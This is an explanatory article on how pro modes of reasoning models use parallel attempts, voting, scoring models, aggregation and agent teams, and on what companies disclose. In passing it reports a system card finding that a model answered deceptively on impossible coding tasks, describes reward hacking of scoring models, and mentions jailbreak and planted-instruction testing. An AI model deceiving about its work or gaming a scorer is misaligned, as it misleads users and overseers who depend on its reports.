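# Parallel test-time compute in commercial reasoning models: how it works, what companies disclose, and what that means for evaluation

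## Reasoning models and what a "pro" mode adds

A reasoning model is a language model that generates intermediate working, often a lot of it, before it gives an answer. Several AI companies sell such models with a default setting and a *pro mode*, which uses more computation on a single request. Pro mode costs more and usually takes longer. The best-known pro modes are OpenAI's, which have "pro" in their names, Google's Deep Think and xAI's Grok Heavy. At least some of them run the model on the same question several times at once and return one answer.

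### Weights, sampling and reasoning tokens

A trained language model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called *weights*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes a neural network as layers of simple processing units, and a weight as the strength of one connection between units. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. After release the weights usually stay fixed, so two customers who use the same model are using the same numbers.

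The same prompt can produce different answers because of *sampling*. A model produces text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step, the model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token that could come next, and the software running it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. If "therefore" has a 60% chance and "however" has 10%, then "however" will come up about one time in ten, and the rest of the answer will build on it. Developers can reduce the randomness, but parallel attempts depend on it, since ten identical attempts are no more useful than one.

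*Reasoning tokens* are the tokens a model generates while working out an answer. They help because the model computes each new token from the text so far, so it can use the result of an early step in every later one. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a model may generate anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, depending on the problem. OpenAI does not show these tokens to API users but bills for them as output. A request can reach its token limit during the reasoning, in which case the customer still pays but may receive no visible text.

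All of this happens at *inference*, when someone uses a trained model. Researchers call the computation used at this stage *test-time compute*. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI improved for most of the past decade mainly because developers used more computation in training. More recently, they have also made large gains by using more computation for each answer.

### One long chain or several attempts

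There are two basic ways to use more test-time compute on a question. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), a post about the reasoning mode of its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, calls them serial and parallel. Serial compute lengthens a single chain of reasoning, while parallel compute produces several separate chains, which a further step must then turn into one answer.

A simple arithmetic problem shows the difference. A shop takes 25% off an $80 coat and then adds 10% sales tax. What does the customer pay?

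With serial compute, the model might begin by subtracting the tax rate from the discount rate, which gives 15% off and a price of $68. A short chain would end there. A longer chain has room for the model to check that answer and correct it. The tax applies to the reduced price of $60, so the tax is $6 and the total is $66.

With parallel compute, three copies of the model receive the same question and work on it without seeing each other's attempts. One goes from $80 to $60 to $66. Another combines the percentages into a single 15% discount, gets $68 and stops. A third multiplies 80 by 0.75 and then by 1.1, and also gets $66. The software around them returns the majority answer, $66, so the wrong attempt is outvoted but never corrected. Voting is the simplest of several methods for producing the final answer. Current models don't get sums this easy wrong, but on hard problems they still produce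 a mix of right and wrong attempts.

Suppose the long chain took 600 tokens, the three short attempts took 180, 200 and 220, and the model generates 100 tokens a second. Both approaches produce 600 tokens, so the output costs the same. The long chain takes six seconds because the model must finish each token before starting the next. The three attempts run at the same time on different hardware, so together they take only as long as the longest one, 2.2 seconds. Compared with a single 200-token attempt, the customer pays three times as much for output and waits 0.2 seconds longer.

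Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, give this a precise form. They count *total tokens*, the sum over all attempts, as a measure of the computation used. They count *sequential tokens*, those that must come one after another, as a measure of the shortest possible delay. For N complete attempts of lengths |x¹| to |xᴺ|:

- total tokens = |x¹| + |x²| + … + |xᴺ|
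- sequential tokens = the largest of |x¹|, |x²|, …, |xᴺ|

The second figure is a lower bound because it assumes that every token takes equally long and that hardware is available for every attempt, and it leaves out any further model call that compares the results. It also rises slowly with N, since a larger batch is more likely to include one very long attempt. One remedy is to start N attempts, stop the rest once the fastest *k* finish, and vote among those *k*. Agarwal and colleagues call this first finish search.

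The cost is easier to observe. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, ran five inexpensive reasoning models on mathematics, programming and other tasks and priced every model call in dollars. One attempt at a mathematics problem by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost 5.1 cents on average, and two attempts cost 9.8 cents. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 2.6 and 5.2 cents. Two attempts also cost about twice as much as one in programming.

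The benefit of a second attempt depended on the task. In programming, where the software could run both candidate programs on the example cases supplied with the problem, a second attempt raised GLM-5's score from 66% to 81%. Across the five models, it turned 31 failures into successes without turning any successes into failures. In mathematics, it made almost no difference, because there is no majority when two answers disagree. Three models scored exactly as before, and the other two each solved one more problem out of 60. DeepSeek's model went from 46 problems solved to 52 when it had three attempts and a further call to choose among them, at 17.6 cents a problem. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, solved 57 with a single attempt at each, at 10.3 cents a problem. So even when more test-time compute improves a model's answers, using a stronger model can be cheaper and more accurate.

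### Where each approach runs out

Longer chains of reasoning do help, within limits. Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on mathematics questions rose with the logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens, so each doubling of the chain added roughly the same number of points. One limit is that the chain has to fit inside the *context window*, the maximum amount of text that a model can process at once. *PaCoRe* (2026) treats this as a central obstacle to very large amounts of test-time compute and describes a way around it. The model makes many attempts in parallel, and short summaries of what they found become the starting point for another round of attempts. With about two million tokens per problem, a small model with 8 billion weights scored 94.5% on a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 93.2% for GPT-5. The method combines parallel and serial reasoning, since attempts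 within a round run in parallel and each round builds on the one before.

Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues compared short and long chains from the same models on problems for which they had both. On the easier problems, DeepSeek-R1 was right 95% of the time in its short chains and 72% in its long ones. On the harder problems, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was right 22% of the time in its short chains and 45% in its long ones. The researchers attribute the difference to the models' training. A setting that only makes a model reason for longer may therefore improve one model and degrade another.

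Parallel attempts have a different weakness, which is that hard problems can require far too many of them. A model that solves a problem in half of its attempts needs two on average to produce a correct answer. At a success rate of one in a thousand, it needs a thousand, and something must still recognize the correct answer among the wrong ones. According to the survey of earlier work in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), once the easy problems are solved, each further problem often takes exponentially more computation, and performance levels off at any budget a user would accept.

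Some tasks also do not allow repeated attempts. An AI agent that has sent an email or deleted a file cannot discard that attempt and try again. Yang and colleagues therefore had their models draft several plans in parallel for such tasks and carry out only one.

An experiment by Anthropic gives an idea of how much computation parallel attempts can use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, using the equivalent of 256 attempts per question and a separate scoring model to pick the best. Each attempt could use up to 64,000 reasoning tokens, for a maximum of about 16 million per question. Anthropic published the result but did not offer the method to customers of that model, so a benchmark score like this can describe a system that nobody outside the company can use.

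### The model and the system around it

The three attempts at the price of the coat all came from one set of weights. Ordinary software sent the question out three times and counted the results to produce a single answer. People who write about AI often use "model" to mean both the weights and the software around them. That is fine for many purposes, but here it obscures the fact that a pro mode changes the software.

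*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and standards documents, and finds that many of them don't clearly distinguish a model from a system. For current AI, it proposes that a *model* is the trained weights together with the architecture, which specifies how to compute with them. A *system* is one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects these parts. The user's prompt is input data, so it belongs to neither. The instructions that a company places before every conversation are part of the system but not the model. Under these definitions, ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-5 is one of the models it has used.

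Under this definition, a rule such as "run the model eight times and return the most common answer" is configuration, so it changes the system but not the model. If the company adds a separately trained scoring model to choose among the attempts, the system contains two models, and the original is unchanged.

A company can therefore sell one set of weights as two products, as OpenAI has done. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that gpt-5-thinking-pro is gpt-5-thinking run with parallel test-time compute. For newer models, OpenAI's developer guide presents pro as a "mode" that customers select in the request. A separate effort setting, which on some models ranges from "none" to "max", controls how much the model reasons. A customer can combine pro mode with low effort, or standard mode with high effort.

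A "pro" product does not have to share its weights with the standard version, however. A company could train the model further to make better use of parallel attempts, and the two products would then be different models as well as different systems. The *PaCoRe* experiments suggest why a company might do this. On a programming benchmark, an 8-billion-weight model without the special training gained nothing from additional test-time compute, while the one with it improved substantially. Customers see only the answers, so they mostly have to rely on the company to tell them whether two products share weights.

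The distinction also matters legally. The European Union's AI Act places different duties on model providers and system providers. Sun and colleagues also describe a Chinese criminal case over a chatbot application called AlienChat. The court held the application's developers, rather than the underlying model, responsible for obscene output because components they had added around the model had elicited it.

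### System cards

A *system card* is a document in which a developer reports its safety tests of a model or product, normally at release. Google calls its versions model cards, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index has an entry for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Outside researchers read these documents to learn what the developer tested and how, and journalists, regulators and businesses deciding whether to build on a model read them too. A card is often the most detailed public account of how the model behaved in testing.

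OpenAI's card for GPT-5 is a typical example. It reports whether the models refuse requests that OpenAI's policies forbid, whether they resist *jailbreaks* (prompts written to get around those refusals), how often they state falsehoods, and whether they follow malicious instructions planted in web pages. According to the card, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that gpt-5-thinking could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the model as if it could and switched on the corresponding safeguards.

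Each number in such a card comes from a particular model in a particular setting. For example, OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking responded deceptively 17% of the time on coding tasks that testers had made impossible to complete, down from 47% for its predecessor, o3. The card uses six labels for the GPT-5 family, five for models and one for the pro setting. The 17% is for gpt-5-thinking in its standard setting.

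## How several attempts become one answer

Some methods pick one of several attempts as the answer, while others use the attempts to write a new answer. Researchers have published many methods of both kinds and tested them mostly on open models, whose weights anyone can download. A company may use any of these methods, a mixture, or something unpublished, so this research does not show which method a given product uses.

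### Coverage and selection

Suppose a model gets a question right with probability *p* each time it tries. It then gets the question wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and *N* independent attempts are all wrong with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. *Coverage*, also called pass@N, is the probability that at least one of them is right:

coverage = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

With *p* = 0.3 and *N* = 8, all eight attempts fail with probability 0.7⁸, or about 6%, so coverage is 94%.

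However, the user will get a correct answer less than 94% of the time, because a *selector* has to find a correct attempt among the eight and may miss it. A selector that picks at random is right 30% of the time, the same as running the model once. A selector that finds a correct attempt in 70% of the cases where one exists is right 0.94 × 0.7 = 66% of the time. Yang and colleagues call that 70% *conversion* and measure it separately from coverage, so they can tell whether a method failed because the model never produced a correct answer or because the selector missed it.

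The formula applies to one question at a time, and using it with a benchmark's average accuracy can be misleading. If a model has *p* = 0.6 for half the questions on a test and *p* = 0 for the other half, its average accuracy is 30%, and putting 0.3 into the formula for eight attempts gives 94% again. But eight attempts would cover nearly all of the first half and none of the second, so the actual coverage is about 50%. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that using the average can overestimate coverage but never underestimate it. The correct method is to compute coverage for each question and then average the results.

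A model's *p* on a question can be low because the model keeps trying the same approach. In *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025) trained models on an arithmetic puzzle using examples of two search strategies. On many puzzles, the models used one strategy almost every time, even when only the other worked. Making the models use each strategy for half of their attempts raised coverage at 1,024 attempts by up to 8% on ordinary puzzles and up to 20% on puzzles that only one strategy could solve.

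Coverage can be high even when a single attempt usually fails. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a coding model solved 15.9% of SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from open-source software projects, with one attempt per issue. With 250 attempts per issue, it produced at least one working fix for 56% of them. The gap persists in recent models. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi et al., 2026) compares one attempt with five on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents. Coverage at five attempts was 13 percentage points higher than single-attempt accuracy for GPT-6 Astra and 21 points higher for Claude Fable 5.1.

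The kind of answer partly determines how much of that gap a system can recover. Software can compare answers to a sum across attempts because only one result is correct, whereas an open-ended prompt, such as a request for advice or an essay, has no single correct result to compare.

| Method | Where the final answer comes from | What it requires | Open-ended prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common answer | Short answers that software can match | No |
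| Best-of-N | The attempt that a separate model scores highest | A scoring model | Yes |
| Executable tests | The attempt that passes the most tests | Something to run or check | No |
| Self-evaluation | The attempt that the model itself rates highest | Further model calls | Yes |
| Aggregation | A new answer, written after reading the attempts | Room for the attempts in the context window | Yes |
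| Orchestration | Partial results that a lead model merges | A task that divides into parts | Yes |

### Majority vote

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced majority voting, the method in the coat example, to language models and called it *self-consistency*. The vote counts only the final answers, not the reasoning behind them. The software has to recognize that "1/2" and "0.5" are the same answer, which is manageable for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but two essays will almost never match.

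As the number of attempts grows, the vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that accuracy converges to a limit that depends only on how the model distributes its answers. The correct answer can therefore win even if the model gives it in a minority of attempts, provided that the mistakes are scattered. If the model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% over a dozen wrong ones, the correct answer wins. If 45% of its attempts instead give the same wrong answer, that answer wins, and more attempts make this outcome more certain.

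This means that more votes can lower accuracy on a test with both easy and hard questions. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the model is right 90% of the time on the easy half and 40% of the time on the hard half. The vote is then right this often:

| Number of votes | 1 | 3 | 11 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 90% | 97% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Hard questions | 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |
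| Average | 65% | 66% | 62% | 51% |

Three votes raise overall accuracy slightly, because accuracy rises more on the easy questions than it falls on the hard ones. With more votes, accuracy on the easy questions can barely improve, so the losses on the hard ones outweigh the gains and overall accuracy falls. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites earlier work that found the same rise and fall in language models and also attributed it to a mixture of easy and hard questions.

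*Odds Law* (2026) states the limit as a theorem about voters who share training, methods or blind spots. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is wrong approaches the probability that these shared factors push each voter's chance of being right below 50%. In the table above, that happens on half of the questions, so the average approaches 50% as the system takes more votes. The paper also gives a formula for the number of independent voters that would be equivalent to *n* voters with correlation γ, which is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ). With a correlation of 0.2, eight voters count as 3.3, and a group of any size counts as no more than five.

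In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) ran two small models without reasoning training 64 times on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science benchmark. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B, but it made a correct answer less likely on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. A few questions improved by as much as 66 or 70 percentage points, which is why the averages still rose.

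Agreement between attempts was also a weak sign that an answer was correct. On the questions where Qwen's attempts agreed most, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama, the figure was 28.6%, lower than on the questions where its attempts agreed least. These models are weak and the questions were very hard for them, so the rates probably do not apply to current commercial models.

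*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) examines how reasoning affects the vote. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can run with reasoning switched on or off, so Althoubi could compare the two modes using identical weights. He sampled eight answers to each question and computed the probability that two wrong answers to the same question would match. Reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks). For the 32-billion-weight model on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 30% to 49%.

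That should make voting less useful, but reasoning also makes the model right more often. The share of questions on which fewer than half the attempts were correct fell from 37% to 14%, and the pattern of errors matters most on those questions. Althoubi found that the two effects roughly cancel. On MATH-500, voting over eight attempts closed about a quarter of the gap between single-attempt accuracy and a perfect score, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

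A vote can give more weight to attempts in which the model appears confident, for example by assigning a high probability to the tokens of its answer. Althoubi tried seven versions of this on eight model configurations and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations beat an ordinary majority vote after a statistical correction for the number of comparisons. Weighting changed the result in only 1.5% of cases, and the weighted vote was right in 56% of those.

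### Best-of-N with a scoring model

*Best-of-N* chooses the answer with a second model instead of a count. This *scoring model*, also called a reward model, takes the prompt and one attempt and outputs a number. The software scores every attempt this way and returns the one with the highest score. Anthropic used this method in its GPQA experiment.

Software can also combine scores with voting. In *weighted voting*, it adds up the scores for each distinct answer and returns the answer with the largest total, so an answer from two attempts scored 0.9 and 0.8 beats an answer from three attempts scored 0.4 each. *Inference Scaling Laws* proves that, with unlimited attempts, weighted voting is more accurate than plain voting as long as the scoring model rates correct solutions higher on average. Weighted voting also did consistently better in the paper's experiments. Althoubi's confidence weights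 came from the same model that wrote the answers, which may be why they added so little.

A scoring model does not need a reference answer, so best-of-N also works on open-ended prompts. "Best" means whatever the scoring model was trained to reward, so the method fails when that model rates a wrong answer above every correct one. Suppose one attempt in a hundred is such an answer. The coverage formula gives an 8% chance of getting at least one in 8 attempts and a 92% chance in 256. So a larger search is more likely to find a correct answer, but also more likely to find a wrong one that the scoring model overrates.

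Researchers call this *reward hacking*. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows the accuracy of ordinary best-of-N rising and then falling as the number of attempts increases. A common explanation is that some attempts are unlike anything in the scoring model's training data, so their scores are unreliable. The paper proposes a more cautious scoring rule, under which accuracy kept improving as attempts were added. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses the problem with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. On datasets where reward hacking occurred, the paper's method beat ordinary best-of-N with much less computation.

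Even when more attempts don't make results worse, they eventually stop helping. *Large Language Monkeys* found that results from both majority voting and scoring models stopped improving after several hundred attempts, while coverage kept rising.

### Executable tests

When the attempts are computer programs, the system can often check them by running each one on example inputs with known outputs. It then returns the program that passes the most tests. For mathematics written in a formal language, a proof checker can check the attempts.

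Yang and colleagues compared choosing a program by the example cases supplied with each problem to asking a model to judge. They applied each method to the same saved programs, so any difference had to come from the selection. Five models each wrote three programs for each of 100 problems, and at least one of the three was correct in 457 of the 500 model-problem pairs. Choosing by the example cases gave a correct program 453 times. When the model that wrote the programs read all three and picked one, it picked a correct one 376 times, and the judging call added to the cost.

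Most of that difference came from missing submissions rather than poor judgement. The judging call often returned no usable choice, so the system submitted nothing. When the researchers had it fall back on the first available program instead, the number of correct submissions rose from 376 to 437. For GLM-5, it rose from 55 to 78 out of 100. A detail like this can easily decide a comparison between two methods, but a short description of either method would leave it out.

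The model judge, with the same fallback, gave the correct answer for 186 of 292 sets of three mathematics answers, where there was no code to run. A majority vote gave 182. The difference is small enough to be chance, and leaving out the judge saved 12% to 21% of the cost.

A program can pass every supplied example and still fail on inputs the examples don't cover, which is how test selection lost four of the 457 cases. Most requests for software describe the task less exactly than competition problems do, and they rarely come with tests.

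### The model as its own judge

When a prompt has no tests to run and no answers to count, a system can ask the model to evaluate its own attempts. In *pointwise* scoring, the simplest version, the model rates one attempt at a time, perhaps out of ten. In *pairwise* scoring, it rates two attempts together, and the software combines the ratings from many pairs into a ranking. The model can also rate larger groups together. In each case, the software returns the top-ranked attempt.

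Buvanesh and colleagues tested how far this can go when the system uses more and more compute for judging. They had two open models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, produce 128 attempts at each problem in mathematics, programming and puzzles. The models then judged these attempts over and over, and the researchers averaged the scores. They compared pointwise scoring, a pairwise tournament that matches attempts with similar scores, and their own method, SCORPIO, which repeatedly shuffles the attempts into groups of four and scores each group together.

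To see why judging fails, they took every pair of one correct and one incorrect attempt and measured how often the incorrect one scored at least as high. If this happens to a particular pair with probability *q*, the error splits into two parts:

*q* = *q*² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Here *q*² is the squared bias, which reflects a systematic preference for the wrong attempt, and *q*(1 − *q*) is the variance, which reflects inconsistency between judgements. Averaging over more judgements removes the inconsistency. If the model picks the wrong attempt 20% of the time, enough repetitions will usually bring *q* close to 0, but if it does so 80% of the time, they bring *q* close to 1 and make the ranking reliably wrong. Like a majority vote, repeated judging therefore settles on the model's usual verdict, even when that verdict is wrong.

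The experiments fit this account. Variance fell as the models did more judging, while bias fell at first and then levelled off. The researchers estimate that with enough computation, bias would make up 91% to 99% of the remaining error. With SCORPIO, the accuracy of the selected answers levelled off an average of 14.3 points below coverage at 128 attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, also ended up below coverage, by 9 points, when it chose among eight of its own attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks.

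How the model compares attempts still matters. SCORPIO beat the better of the other two methods by 2 to 7 points in mathematics and puzzles, though all three were about equally accurate in programming. Showing the model several attempts at once generally helped, but the bias increased on programming problems when there were eight in a group. In a preliminary experiment, using a different model as the judge reduced the bias of Qwen3.5-4B, presumably because the two models make some different mistakes.

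A judge can also score unfinished attempts, which saves the compute needed to complete bad ones. Buvanesh and colleagues paused all attempts every 2,048 tokens and kept the top-scoring three quarters. With GPT-OSS-20B, this beat the best alternative on programming problems by 10 points. But results depend heavily on how attempts are scored. *Beam search*, an older technique, keeps the partial answers with the highest probability under the model. Agarwal and colleagues found that the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B dropped sharply when beam search kept more than two partial answers.

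### Writing a new answer from the attempts

All the methods described so far return one of the original attempts, or an answer that several of them share. An *aggregator* is a model call that reads the prompt and several attempts and writes a new answer. It might combine a correct lemma from one attempt with a correct calculation from another, or find a mistake because two attempts disagree. The input is only text, so the method works on open-ended prompts. If the attempts don't fit in the context window, the system has to shorten them first.

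Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, first tried aggregation on three existing models with no special training. Across four sets of competition mathematics problems, it was more accurate than both single attempts and majority voting. One of the three models was Kimi-K2-Thinking, a large reasoning model, so the gain was not limited to small models.

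They also asked whether an aggregator can produce a correct answer when all the attempts are wrong. In their tests on two small Qwen models, accuracy after repeated aggregation never rose above the initial coverage at four attempts, and they conclude that the models could not build correct solutions from incorrect ones. Making the attempts more varied by increasing the randomness of the sampling raised accuracy after aggregation from 74.1% to 75.2% and coverage from 81.0% to 81.7%, while single-attempt accuracy stayed at about 66%.

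That suggested a way to train a model for the job. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each correct attempt, which tends to make a model's attempts more alike. Aggarwal and colleagues' method, ParaGator, trains one model for both roles. When the model writes the initial attempts, the reward depends on whether at least one in a group is correct, so there is a benefit in trying different approaches. When it aggregates, only a correct final answer earns a reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with no previous instruction training, and compared several versions on four mathematics benchmarks. The average accuracies were:

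| Training | Single attempt | After three rounds of aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 11.5% |
| Reward for each correct attempt | 24.9% | 28.1% |
| Aggregation only, on attempts prepared in advance | 19.7% | 31.5% |
| ParaGator | 26.2% | 34.0% |

Without training, this model got worse with every round. Adding aggregation to a system does not guarantee an improvement, because the model may lack the skill to do it well.

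The results also show that coverage is a hard limit for a selector but not for an aggregator. The model trained only to aggregate reached 31.5%, although its initial coverage at four attempts was just 27.4%. This may be because each problem had 32 initial solutions, so later rounds could draw on more than four of them. Or the training may have made the model better at solving problems when it can see earlier attempts. The finding that aggregation stays below coverage therefore applies to the untrained models, not to every aggregator.

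### Repeated rounds

The system can feed an aggregator's new answer back into another round of aggregation. In *recursive self-aggregation*, the system starts with a pool of attempts, and the model writes each attempt in the next pool after reading a few randomly chosen ones from the current pool. After several rounds, the system returns an answer from the last pool. The *PaCoRe* method described earlier has a similar structure but passes on short summaries instead of whole attempts.

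This lets both correct ideas and errors spread through the pool. Buvanesh and colleagues ran ten rounds on programming problems and found that increasing the pool from 8 attempts to 128 lowered the final accuracy by 6 points and took about 16 times the computation. On one problem, they traced part of the decline to failed tool calls. The task required a complete program, but 5.8% of the initial attempts failed because they tried to call an external tool that was not available. The model copied these calls from attempts it had read, and by the end 40% of the attempts in the pool included them. When the system discarded the lower-scoring half of the pool after each round, the failed calls nearly disappeared and accuracy on that problem rose from 40% to 87%.

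A pool can also stop changing. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* calls a set of answers an *attractor* if the process tends to enter it and is then unlikely to leave. An attractor is harmless if it contains the right answer. The researchers tested three methods that build on earlier answers, using three models and three sets of problems, and 53.8% of runs entered an attractor within four steps. Recursive self-aggregation did so most often, in 61% to 89% of runs. The researchers estimate that accuracy would rise by at least 5.8 points if runs escaped the attractors that hold only wrong answers in cases where the model could have found a right one.

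The proposed remedy is to switch between different models from one step to the next, since an answer that traps one model may not trap another. Switching reduced the share of runs that reached an attractor by 21 points and raised the accuracy of recursive self-aggregation by at least 2.2 points. It also found correct answers that the same number of independent attempts missed. However, such a system combines the abilities of several models rather than giving one model more computation.

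### Orchestrators and teams of agents

An *orchestrator* is a model that divides a task into parts, gives each part to another model instance, called a *subagent*, and merges the results. The coverage formula no longer applies, because the subagents are not all attempting the same task. The final answer depends on whether the orchestrator divides the task sensibly, whether each subagent completes its part, and whether the orchestrator can fit the results together.

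Every handover is another place where the system can fail. Experiments by Yang and colleagues with drafting several plans show the difficulty, although they did not test an orchestrator. On 160 tasks that involved operating simulated apps, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 78 successes to 82 with two plans, but the average across five models fell by more than 4 points. With MiniMax M2.5, some stage of the procedure failed in 159 of the 160 tasks, often because the model had supplied no plan or a badly formatted choice, so its result is almost no evidence about whether comparing plans is a good idea.

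*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to organize up to 100 agents on 12 long tasks, including formal mathematics, optimizing code for graphics chips and developing a browser exploit. Every agent was a copy of Qwen3.8-27B, worked for 12 hours and could submit solutions to a program that scored them. Some agents worked alone. Others worked in teams without roles or a manager, and could post and read notes on their team's forum.

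Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. On the formal mathematics task, the best separate agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8. Ten teams of ten also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where both were tried, by 8% to 30%.

They explain this with a simple model. If the scores of *N* independent runs follow a normal distribution, then

expected best score = mean + *a*ₙ × standard deviation

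where *a*ₙ depends only on the number of runs. It is 0 for one run, about 1.5 for 10 and about 2.5 for 100. On a machine-learning task, single agents scored 52.1 on average with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of 10 should score about 92. Cooperation raises the average by more than the smaller number of runs costs. One large team gets no benefit from variation between runs, since there is only one run, and its average score does not necessarily grow with its size. The model correctly predicted whether teams or separate agents would win on 9 of the 12 tasks. It overestimated the best separate agents where the distribution of scores was far from normal, for instance because many runs failed.

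Adding an orchestrator, an agent that assigned the work and collected reports, made the teams worse. The other agents could not communicate with one another. On three tasks, these teams scored below both the self-organized teams and the separate agents at every budget. On one of those tasks, locating a source of groundwater pollution, the best of ten orchestrated teams scored 68.4, while the average self-organized team scored 76.5. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to workers having to wait for the orchestrator and learning of each other's findings only through it. They tested one orchestrator design with one fairly small model, and a model that its developer had trained to delegate might do better.

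All 12 tasks came with a program that could score any submission, so choosing the best team was easy. For an open-ended request, a system would need one of the weaker selectors to choose between the teams' results, and Wang and colleagues do not solve that problem.

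## What the companies have said about their products

Most of what outsiders know about how pro modes work comes from the companies' announcements and documentation. Four facts would be enough to match a product to a published method: how many attempts it makes, how it turns them into one answer, whether the attempts can influence one another, and whether the company trained the model to work this way. OpenAI has disclosed all four for *ultra*, a setting that runs a team of agents, but almost none for its pro modes. Google and xAI have disclosed some. Anthropic has published the most exact descriptions of parallel attempts, which it wrote to explain benchmark scores.

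### OpenAI's pro modes

OpenAI released its first pro mode, o1 pro, in December 2024 and a successor, o3-pro, in June 2025. It described both as versions of the ordinary model that use more computation. On its *o3-pro* page for developers, OpenAI writes that the model "uses more compute to think harder and provide consistently better answers." That description could fit either a single longer chain of reasoning or many parallel attempts.

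Two technical details on the same page are relevant to the question but don't settle it. OpenAI offers o3-pro only through an interface that supports "multi-turn model interactions before responding", so the system may call the model several times before it answers. But a model that searches the web or runs code needs several calls too. o3-pro also cannot *stream*, meaning send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. A system that picks one of several finished attempts could not stream either, because it has nothing to send until it has picked. But OpenAI may have left the feature out for other reasons.

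After xAI released Grok 4 Heavy in July 2025, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in the newsletter Interconnects that there was too little information to tell which of Grok 4 Heavy, o3-pro and Deep Research (OpenAI's agent for long web searches) were similar. He added that people in the industry assumed there were two kinds of parallel compute, one of which relied on an orchestrator.

OpenAI was more specific about GPT-5, stating in the August 2025 system card that gpt-5-thinking-pro uses parallel test-time compute. OpenAI calls gpt-5-thinking-pro a "setting", which suggests that it uses the standard weights. The description omits the number of attempts and how the system reduces them to one answer.

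The same card lists gpt-5-thinking-pro as the successor to o3-pro. The list matches products by their place in OpenAI's range, so it doesn't show that o3-pro also worked in parallel. It pairs GPT-4o with gpt-5-main in the same way, although those are different models.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it made pro a setting in the API rather than a separate model. According to *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, developers now keep the ordinary model name and set the reasoning.mode parameter to "pro". OpenAI supports this parameter for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models, and requests run in standard mode by default.

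Developers choose the mode and the reasoning effort separately, and GPT-5.6 defaults to medium effort in both modes. This design suggests that pro mode does more than make the model reason for longer, since the effort setting already does that.

OpenAI does not explain how pro mode works. It recommends the mode for difficult tasks "that need more model work", and one sentence in its guide may describe the method: "Pro mode aggregates the model work performed to produce the final answer". "Aggregates" might mean that an aggregator reads several attempts and writes a new answer. It might also mean only that OpenAI adds up the tokens, since the rest of the sentence is about how it bills them. "Model work" is also vague and could mean separate attempts, calls to a judge or repeated rounds of revision.

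The description does not include the word "parallel", which OpenAI had used for GPT-5. According to the guide, older pro models "keep their current behavior", so the new mode may work differently from them. OpenAI's statements about GPT-5 may therefore not apply to GPT-5.6 or GPT-6.

### OpenAI's ultra setting

OpenAI has been much more open about ultra, which it launched alongside GPT-5.6. The GPT-5.6 family has three sizes, the largest called Sol. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* introduced ultra as a mode that goes beyond a single agent "by leveraging subagents". The full announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), specifies that ultra coordinates "four agents in parallel by default".

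Ultra and pro are separate products. In the chat part of ChatGPT, subscribers to the more expensive plans can choose Sol Pro. Ultra is available in ChatGPT Work, which is for longer professional tasks, and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. ChatGPT Work and Codex also have a "max" effort setting, which gives the model more time to reason and check its work but does not add agents.

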